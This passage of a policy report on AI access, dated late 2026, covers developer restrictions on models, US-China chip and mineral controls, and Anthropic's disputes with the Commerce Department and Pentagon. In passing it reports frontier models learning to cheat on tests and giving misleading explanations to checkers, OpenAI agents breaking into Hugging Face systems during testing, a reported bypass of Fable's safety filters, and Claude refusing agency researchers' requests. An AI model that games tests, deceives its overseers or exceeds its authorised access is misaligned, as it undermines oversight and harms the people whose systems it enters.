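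Anthropic has since disclosed the restriction but kept it in place. Fable's apps now openly pass such requests to an Opus model, and its API gives a reason for each refusal. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that a visible filter takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses. It said that a hidden filter can be narrower and had let the company launch sooner, but called this the wrong trade-off.

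Anthropic says it imposed the restriction because Claude could speed up other developers who lack adequate safeguards, though it says it is unsure how serious this risk is. But Anthropic describes these measures as "competitive use safeguards" in a System Card heading. The safety reason may be sincere, but the restriction also protects Anthropic's lead.

Lambert accepted the cyber and biology filters as consistent and within Anthropic's rights. Lambert objected that Anthropic had told users about those filters but hidden this one, which made it look like an attempt to entrench the company's position. Lambert welcomed the reversal but said it did not fully restore trust.

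Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, made a broader complaint in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. His main objection was that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its own to make, and making the filter visible does not address that.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's strongest models may not be for sale. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many of the company's own tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both models heavily for programming and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell. The fact that a model is unreleased therefore doesn't prove that it is dangerous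 or that the company is hoarding it.

By November, some staff were asking whether future frontier models should ever be released outside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI models and human control over them. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly had internal models far more capable than their public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two worries from the report: training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat, and the most advanced models sometimes gave misleading explanations that satisfied the people checking them.

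Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle course, in which the companies would offer the models' abilities only through narrower products for business, science and mathematics.

This doubt calls for a different remedy than the fear of misuse does. Limiting access to trusted customers guards against misuse, but a model that acts against instructions may do harm in anyone's hands, including its developer's. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's own testing, so keeping those agents off the market would not have prevented the break-in.

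IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Anthropic making the same point to Axios, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use does limit how many people can run a model and makes them easier to monitor. It also leaves the developer with all the model's benefits, which a company would want if it had decided the model was too valuable to sell.

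### Safety at the price of concentration

The best argument for restricting a model is that a release can be impossible to undo. Once attackers have used a model to find a flaw or design a pathogen, they keep what they learned even if the developer withdraws the model. A developer that waits can still release the model later, and most of Mythos's abilities reached the public within nine weeks.

Konwinski accepts that these dangers are real but argues that secrecy makes them harder to manage. Aviation and medicine became safer because many people could examine mistakes and challenge assumptions. If researchers can study the best models only by joining one of a few companies, fewer people will find the faults. Konwinski proposes a well-funded public research effort but admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets.

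Leicht expects restrictions to grow but shares much of this concern. Start-ups that cannot use the best models cannot discover new uses for them, and countries without access may become poorer and less secure than those with it.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Error correction works well when mistakes are survivable and many people can see them, which is true of most research on AI models but not of step-by-step instructions for making a weapon. This supports narrow limits on particular abilities much more than limits on AI research in general. Konwinski's objection to private gatekeepers applies to both kinds of limit, because it concerns who decides, whatever their motives.

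### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

A restriction is evidence of a safety motive only if a purely commercial company would probably have acted differently. Suppose that 60 percent of safety-minded companies would set an end date for a restriction, but only 20 percent of purely commercial ones would. Seeing an end date should then triple the odds that the motive is safety. An announcement that a model is dangerous is much weaker evidence, because either kind of company might make it.

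**Published criteria** make it harder for a developer to invent a reason later for withholding a model. OpenAI has published capability levels for cyber risk, and judged that GPT-5.6-Cyber reached "High" but not "Critical". Anthropic has similar thresholds for biological weapons. Its limit on AI research is less clearly defined, because Anthropic gave examples of what it would block but didn't say what level of danger triggered the limit. One weakness of fixed criteria is that developers might game the tests that regulators rely on, as the start-up founder Siméon Campos told Axios, according to *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

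**Whether the developer applies the same rule to its own products** is the most revealing test, because the developer would gain commercially from an exception. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that searches software for flaws. In June it ran on models that anyone could buy, but it now runs on Mythos 5.2, which competing toolmakers can use only if Anthropic approves them. There may be a good safety reason, since a finished tool can be built to do less harm than direct access to the model. But Anthropic is deciding which of its own competitors get access. The limit on AI research fails the test more clearly, because Anthropic uses its own models for the kind of work it restricts for others.

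A **time limit** on a restriction can be a condition instead of a date. A restriction meant to stop misuse loses most of its purpose once the public can get an equally capable model elsewhere without safeguards, so a developer could promise to lift it then. Neither Glasswing nor Daybreak began with such a promise, though both companies said they expected to widen access and later did. Anthropic has named no date or condition for ending its restriction on AI research.

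**Outside review** has so far focused more on the models than on how developers choose customers. Before Fable's release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around its filters and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Such tests can show whether a model is dangerous and whether its filters work. To check for favouritism, a reviewer would also need to see who applied for access, whom the developer turned down and why.

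## When does a government cut another country off?

A government can cut another country off from an input only if it has authority over the supplier and agencies able to enforce its orders. A government with that power may threaten a cut-off to win a concession, impose one to keep an adversary weaker, or reserve scarce goods for buyers at home. The United States has pursued or debated each of these aims in its AI chip policy, while China has mostly used its minerals to bargain.

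### Authority over the supplier

These two requirements come from Farrell and Newman, who add that governments have to work together if a network's hubs are in several countries.

Washington can give orders to Nvidia, which is American, but ASML is Dutch. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) describes how the United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan into restricting chipmaking equipment alongside it. China's mineral refiners are in China, so Beijing can restrict their exports without a partner. In 2025 it also claimed authority over some trade outside its borders.

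Even when a government has the right agencies, disagreement between them can delay controls. When the US Commerce Department issued new chip rules in November 2026, it unusually noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written them. According to wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently complained that Commerce was holding up tougher controls. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying Lutnick had not wanted to worsen relations with China.

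### What a threat can extract

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a powerful state, or hegemon, that can threaten to withhold its inputs from other countries. A target gives in as long as doing so leaves it better off than losing access, so the most the hegemon can extract is the difference between what the target earns with the inputs and what it would earn without them.

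Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country earns 100 a year with access and 60 without it. The hegemon can demand concessions worth up to 40, which leaves the country with 60. If the country builds a domestic alternative, it earns 95 with access and 80 without, after paying for the alternative. The hegemon can then demand at most 15, which leaves the country with 80. The alternative makes the country 20 better off, although the two sides together are 5 poorer.

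The hegemon would have done better to restrain itself. If it had promised never to take more than 18, and the country had believed the promise, the hegemon would have received 18 instead of 15, and the country would have kept 82 without building anything. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations can limit a powerful state's coercion so that other countries remain willing to depend on it.

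Without such a promise, each country protects itself and ignores the harm its defences do to others. In the paper's simplest model, which concerns payment systems, every country ends up using only its own system. All would have been better off with neither the coercion nor the defences.

Countries that risked being cut off tried to build alternatives long before AI. Farrell and Newman recall that before the First World War, Britain had a near-monopoly on the communications behind world trade and planned to use it against its enemies. Germany, which depended on undersea cables that Britain controlled, tried to develop wireless instead.

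In the model, the hegemon never has to carry out its threat. Real governments do impose cut-offs, sometimes because they want the other side to go without the input and would accept no concession. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 1999 theory by Drezner that adversaries have reasons to impose sanctions regardless of how likely the sanctions are to work. This would explain why governments keep using them despite their poor record.

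### How a small alternative weakens a threat

Clayton and colleagues also give a formula for how much more an input costs a buyer who loses some of its foreign suppliers. If those suppliers had a share w of the buyer's spending on foreign supplies of the input, the cost is multiplied by:

(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

Here s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. At s = 3, if one supplier's price rises 1 percent relative to a competitor's, its relative sales fall by about 3 percent. The formula requires s to be greater than 1.

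For example, if the lost suppliers received 80 percent of spending and s is 3, the multiplier is 0.2 to the power of −1/2, or about 2.2. The table also shows results for the values of s that Clayton and colleagues use for goods and for financial services.

| Share of spending lost | Goods (s = 6) | s = 3 | Financial services (s = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
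| 95% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 47 |

A hegemon's power depends most on the last few percent of the market. With s at 3, a hegemon that controls 95 percent of supply can make the input 4.5 times as expensive. If other suppliers expand from 5 to 20 percent, the multiplier falls to 2.2, which removes almost two-thirds of the price increase. A target can therefore escape most of the pressure without replacing its main supplier.

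The table also helps explain why Washington relies so often on financial sanctions. In many countries, the United States and its allies provide more than 80 or 90 percent of foreign financial services, which are hard to replace. China's power comes almost entirely from manufactured goods, which are easier to replace.

The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell more without raising their prices. That may be reasonable when a small country needs replacements, but not when China needs advanced memory chips and every factory is already at full capacity. The formula also assumes that the cut-off works. China's 99 percent share of gallium production would give a multiplier of 10 at s = 3, yet American importers paid only about 30 percent more on average in 2025, probably because of resale through third countries.

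The formula fails when there is no substitute. At a share of 100 percent the multiplier is infinite, so the buyer cannot get what it needs at any price. A chipmaker without access to ASML's most advanced machines has to wait until someone else builds a comparable one. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working machine of its own before 2030.

### Who cuts off whom?

Governments usually target countries that would lose more from a cutoff than their own would. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, tested this with a model of trade among 80 economies. They cut all trade between each pair of countries in turn, let companies partly replace their lost trading partners, and compared the share of economic activity each country lost. They counted the country that lost the smaller share as more powerful.

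In the median pair, the weaker country lost a share of its activity more than four times as large as the stronger country did. The United States was stronger than all 79 of its partners, and China was stronger than all of its partners except the United States. A complete break between the two would reduce China's activity by about 1.4 percent and that of the United States by about 0.6 percent.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil then collected 45 government decisions to restrict trade in goods between 1998 and 2022. In 32 of the 36 cases that were not retaliation, the government that imposed the restriction was the stronger side. The other nine were retaliations, and the retaliating government was stronger in only three, as one would expect when a country is responding to a stronger opponent. In a larger database of sanctions, the stronger side acted in 170 of 185 episodes.

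Governments usually cut off countries weaker than themselves. This holds in 94 of 109 episodes even after excluding those started by the United States and China, which are stronger than nearly every possible target. All four governments that moved first against a stronger country did so after a territorial or other political shock. Two of them, India against China in 2020 and Pakistan against India in 2019, were much weaker than their targets.

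These results are less useful for predicting a cut-off of a single input. The model divides each economy into only 50 industries, so it cannot show the effect of losing one metal or one machine. In the model, China is the weaker side against the United States, yet China's rare-earth controls were alarming enough in 2025 to help bring about a truce.

### American chip controls: denial, then a fee

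In 2022, the Biden administration banned the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China and restricted the tools for making them. It wanted to slow down Chinese AI that the military could use, so China could not gain access by making concessions.

*The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (Reason, 2025) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found export controls reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion within 20 days. This drop reflects the losses investors expected, and actual losses may have been larger or smaller.

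Under President Trump, Washington removed some of these barriers and put a price on others. In May 2025 it scrapped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip controls worldwide. In July it lifted restrictions on chip-design software, and in August it began granting some export licences in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue.

In January 2026 the U.S. government cleared the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the conditions included outside review and a limit tied to sales to American customers. The fee raises money but does little to keep the chips out of military laboratories.

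According to Modern Diplomacy's *The Weaponisation of Supply Chains*, no Nvidia chips had arrived in China under the relaxed rules by mid-May, partly because Beijing favoured domestic suppliers. But Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

In November, new rules tightened the policy again by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because Chinese buyers had obtained chips through other countries or rented them in data centres there. China's foreign ministry called the rules economic coercion.

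The rules also cover chips that customers already have. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) explains that a data centre abroad can need an American licence if it starts using such chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Washington therefore keeps some control over the chips after delivery, which an ordinary export ban does not give it.

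On 17 November, the day after the government issued the rules, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping even the chips it was allowed to sell to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The company was under heavy political pressure at the time, so a government may sometimes bring about a cut-off without ordering one.

### First claim for American buyers

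The GAIN AI Act would have restricted exports for the benefit of American customers. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed it in 2025. Before selling advanced chips to China or another "country of concern", a company would have had to certify that it had offered them to American customers first and that none of those customers were still waiting.

The company would also have had to certify that the foreign buyer was not getting better prices and would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside its home market. That last condition is easier to justify as protection for American business than as a security measure.

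Nvidia said the bill would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it after the White House and Nvidia opposed it. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Nvidia's campaign is a good example of what Farrell and Newman warn about, that powerful domestic interests can stop a state from using a hub it controls.

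The limit on H200 sales keeps part of the idea. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, seemed to have softened his position by December 2026, when he told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. He added that he did not know the details of Banks's bill.

If a law like this ever passes, foreign buyers could lose access without provoking it. Their supply would depend on how many chips American companies wanted, and that demand is highest when other buyers are also short of chips.

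### China's minerals: a ban that can be switched back on

China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and some very hard industrial materials. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for new American restrictions on chip technology, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

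Rare earths, a group of metals used in products from electronics to missile guidance systems, gave China more leverage. China imposed export controls on seven of them in April 2025, as Trump was raising tariffs, and greatly expanded the controls in October. Bessent said China had "pointed a bazooka" at the industries of the free world.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month and reached an understanding on trade. In November, China suspended the gallium ban and the expanded rare-earth controls for a year. The two countries had already announced a framework deal in June, which Farrell and Newman, writing in Foreign Affairs, treat as a turning point.

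This fits Clayton and colleagues' theory better than the American chip ban did. China showed what it could do, got negotiations, and kept the option of doing it again. But it also gave its customers a reason to buy elsewhere. In a survey by the European Union's chamber of commerce in China, one in three companies said they were looking to move their sourcing, according to The Signal's *An age of coercion* (2026). If even some of them succeed, China's next threat will be weaker.

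### Where things stand in December 2026

| Input | Current position |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips | The United States bans their sale to China |
| Nvidia's H200 | Washington allows sales to vetted Chinese companies, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony | China has suspended its ban on sales to the United States until 27 January 2027, but still requires licences and bars sales for American military use |
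| Rare earths | China has suspended its expanded controls until 10 January 2027 |

The rare-earth suspension and the wider trade truce both expire on 10 January. China extended its suspensions by only two months each, so it can renew the threat soon if talks go badly. On 25 November, the United States announced plans for new tariffs, including a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and China said it reserved the right to respond.

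Congress may make the American side harder to negotiate with. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three bills on chip controls to the annual defence bill. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but Congress had not yet voted on the final version.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. The Chip Security Act would require companies to check where their chips are, and the MATCH Act targets chipmaking equipment. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, warns that the proposals would press allied equipment makers to follow American rules or face wider American controls. ASML has the most to lose, because it expects about 20 percent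 of its revenue this year to come from China.

The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed the OVERWATCH Act in January by endorsing a complaint that it would limit the president's freedom to act. That limit is a drawback if chips are something to trade for rare earths. The bill's supporters see it as an advantage because they don't want the chips to be for sale at all.

### Did the chip controls slow Chinese AI?

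Critics argue that the main effect of the controls has been to make China less dependent on American suppliers. Pham and Scholten point out that self-sufficiency in chips and AI is a central aim of China's latest five-year plan, and that every new restriction strengthens the case for it. A former congressman who wrote in Townhall had voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded to those rules by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls.

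Huawei's sales seem to support this argument, but the number of chips sold is a poor measure of computing power. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will still fall even further behind Nvidia in computing power unless it can buy foreign memory.

China already wanted its own chip industry before the 2022 export controls. Pham and Scholten mention the state-owned company Fujian Jinhua, which American prosecutors accused of taking designs from the memory maker Micron. A court acquitted it in 2024, but its Taiwanese partner had pleaded guilty in 2020. The controls probably did make Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips.

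Other critics say that computing power matters less than it used to. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that developers such as DeepSeek have made up for this with more efficient methods. DeepSeek released a competitive model much more cheaply than its American rivals.

That example has become less convincing. American officials say that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, trained models on banned Blackwell chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting the same. If so, the developers relied on smuggled or rented chips as well as clever engineering. This would show that Chinese developers can get around the controls, but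 not that they can do without the chips.

The behavior of Chinese companies is better evidence that the controls hurt. They bought $2.4 billion of licensed Nvidia chips in one quarter, although the best of them were two generations old and carried a 25 percent American charge. They have also smuggled chips and rented them abroad. They would have little reason to do this if Huawei could meet their needs. When Washington restricted these rentals in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

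The controls have therefore probably reduced Chinese developers' computing power without keeping their models far behind. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Neither Chatham House nor Pham and Scholten estimate how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy computing power freely, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

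Pham and Scholten's most persuasive criticism is that Washington has been inconsistent. Controls delay China only while they last, but they give it a reason to build its own industry from the day Washington announces them. By relaxing the controls in 2025 and 2026 and then tightening them again, Washington gave up some of the delay but left China's incentive in place. Pham and Scholten would prefer narrow controls on technology with direct military uses, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them.

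The coming year may provide a better test. With Nvidia's legal shipments halted and chip rentals abroad restricted, Chinese developers will depend more on Huawei, smuggled chips and chips they already own. If computing power is still the main constraint, their models should fall further behind.

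## Can a government order an AI company to close or open access?

In 2026 the US government made opposite demands of Anthropic. In February the Pentagon told the company to let the military use its Claude models without Anthropic's limits. Anthropic refused and sued over the penalties that followed. In June the Commerce Department told it to deny all foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic complied the same day.

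### Nineteen days without Fable

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government sent a letter that Friday ordering the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

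The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

An American official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used its power over exports, which can apply even inside the United States. American rules can treat a foreign engineer's use of a controlled technology in a California office as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

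Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Businesses lost the model even if all their staff were American. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for indirect connections to it too, because some software switches automatically to a developer's latest model. Switching to a substitute could also require new checks, for example under promises a company had made to its own clients. But the damage was limited because customers had had only three days to build anything around Fable.

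The government was worried about a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this worry to a report by Amazon researchers, who got the model to do some security work that its filters should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive reportedly also raised concerns, though Anthropic's timeline mentions only the researchers. Amazon had a lot to lose from a shutdown because it was an investor in Anthropic.

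Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing special. It tested several other models, including older and weaker ones, and all of them could reproduce the report's most serious result. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. When Anthropic published its first statement, the government had given it only verbal evidence.

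If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable took almost nothing away from attackers. The company had an interest in that result, but it says the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The government could point to more than this one technique. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a general way past the filters, which would give them access to the full hacking ability of Mythos. An official who saw a partial bypass within three days of the release could reasonably want to stop and check.

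Nationality was a poor test for that danger, though, because a bypass works just as well for an American criminal, who would have kept access under the directive as written. The department had a fast tool that sorts people by citizenship, and Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not sort its users that way.

### What Anthropic gave to get it back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners", at first American organisations, according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

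Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic also made broader promises. The company will give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It will also assign staff to work with government testers, set aside computing power for them, and tell them quickly about serious bypasses.

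Some of these promises continued nearly two years of work with the government, and Anthropic might have offered the rest without any pressure. But it made them while the department controlled whether it could sell its best product. By the logic of Clayton and colleagues' model, a threat can win large concessions from a company with that much to lose. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

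The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone else could find it. Anthropic says the June bypass would score very low on the first criterion. Such a scale could shorten arguments like June's, but it would not limit what a government may do, whatever the score.

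### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

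In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs the negotiation from emails and sworn statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

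Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work. Hegseth said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Using the Act would treat the company as essential, even though the "supply chain risk" label would treat it as too dangerous to use.

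At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Taken literally, this would have made Amazon and Google choose between their military contracts and a company they partly own and supply with computing power. A customer that buys enough from a developer's suppliers can therefore threaten the developer's inputs as well as its sales.

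The formal designation of 3 March was narrower, covering only national security systems. Treasury, the State Department and other agencies had already begun dropping Claude. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Yet on 4 March, two days after writing the memo in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

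### Who could switch Claude off?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. A supplier that could do this would have significant power over an army.

The military's Claude runs on systems that Anthropic cannot reach, so once the model is installed, the company cannot see requests, alter the model or shut it down. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was a written rule that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Fable, by contrast, was a hosted model, so the company could withdraw it in an evening.

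The government dropped the claim about remote control during the lawsuit and argued instead that Anthropic might one day deliver a sabotaged update. But Claude is not updated like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each one before anyone relies on it.

Testing might still miss a well-hidden flaw. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, one appeals judge called Claude "a fundamental black box" and another called it unpredictable. But the models the Pentagon would buy in its place are equally opaque and unpredictable, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'.

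### One set of facts, two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
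| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic had no basis in the law he cited. The ruling did not entitle Anthropic to a contract, and the judge noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

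The appeals court read the other law more broadly. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern, and resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority accepted the fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, based partly on evidence that Claude had refused requests from researchers at another agency.

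That incident proves little about military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version for national security work. Anthropic also helped resolve the problem. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government."

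The Pentagon's complaint about depending on Anthropic is stronger than its evidence of sabotage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. A commander would not want to have to work out what a contract clause means during a battle. Both courts left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier, but they disagreed over whether it could also make its contractors stop using Anthropic's products for military work.

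Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the appeals court's reasoning could extend to other companies. If the ability to influence a product is enough on its own to make a company a risk, the label could also apply to a cloud provider that says it will shut off a service unless the government pays its bills.

Both rulings stood in late November. A permanent injunction blocks the label under the first law, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. Under the second law, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from its contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says contractors don't have to do so until a contracting officer tells them in writing.

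On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

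Neither court decided whether a government can force a developer to open its model. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, so that threat remains untested. A ruling that lets the government refuse a product does not establish that it may commandeer one. The government also had reasons not to push Anthropic too far. By April, according to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had started using Mythos, while the government's lawyers were still defending the label in court.

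### Sanctions that reach through a cloud company

A government can also close access without addressing the supplier at all, by making a customer legally dangerous to serve.

In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft owns about 49 percent. Neither India nor the United States had done so. A few days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other office services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, saying that it had paid for the services and that Microsoft was acting on its own reading of European law. Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month.

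The case of the International Criminal Court is less clear. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, since Khan could have lost his email account while the court kept its contract. They do not establish whether Microsoft or the court decided to cancel the account.

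Sanctions lead companies to cut off more customers than the law requires. Suppose a hypothetical customer brings in $1 million a year in profit, but there is a 5 percent chance that serving it would break sanctions and cost the supplier $50 million. The expected penalty is $2.5 million, so the supplier drops the customer even though serving it is 95 percent likely to be legal. The government that imposed the sanctions may not have wanted this and may not know it happened.

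Nayara got its services back quickly because it could go to a local court and its government cared about its fuel supply. An individual under American sanctions has neither advantage against an American company.

### The executive order on frontier models

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable directive, President Trump signed an executive order on how the government would examine new AI models. He had withdrawn an earlier version amid worries that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

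The order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests that determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". Roll Call (2026) reports that developers may then submit such a model up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", and may work with the agencies to choose those partners.

Participation is voluntary, but lawyers doubted from the start that it would feel voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted that it sets up an extensive system for reviewing models before release.

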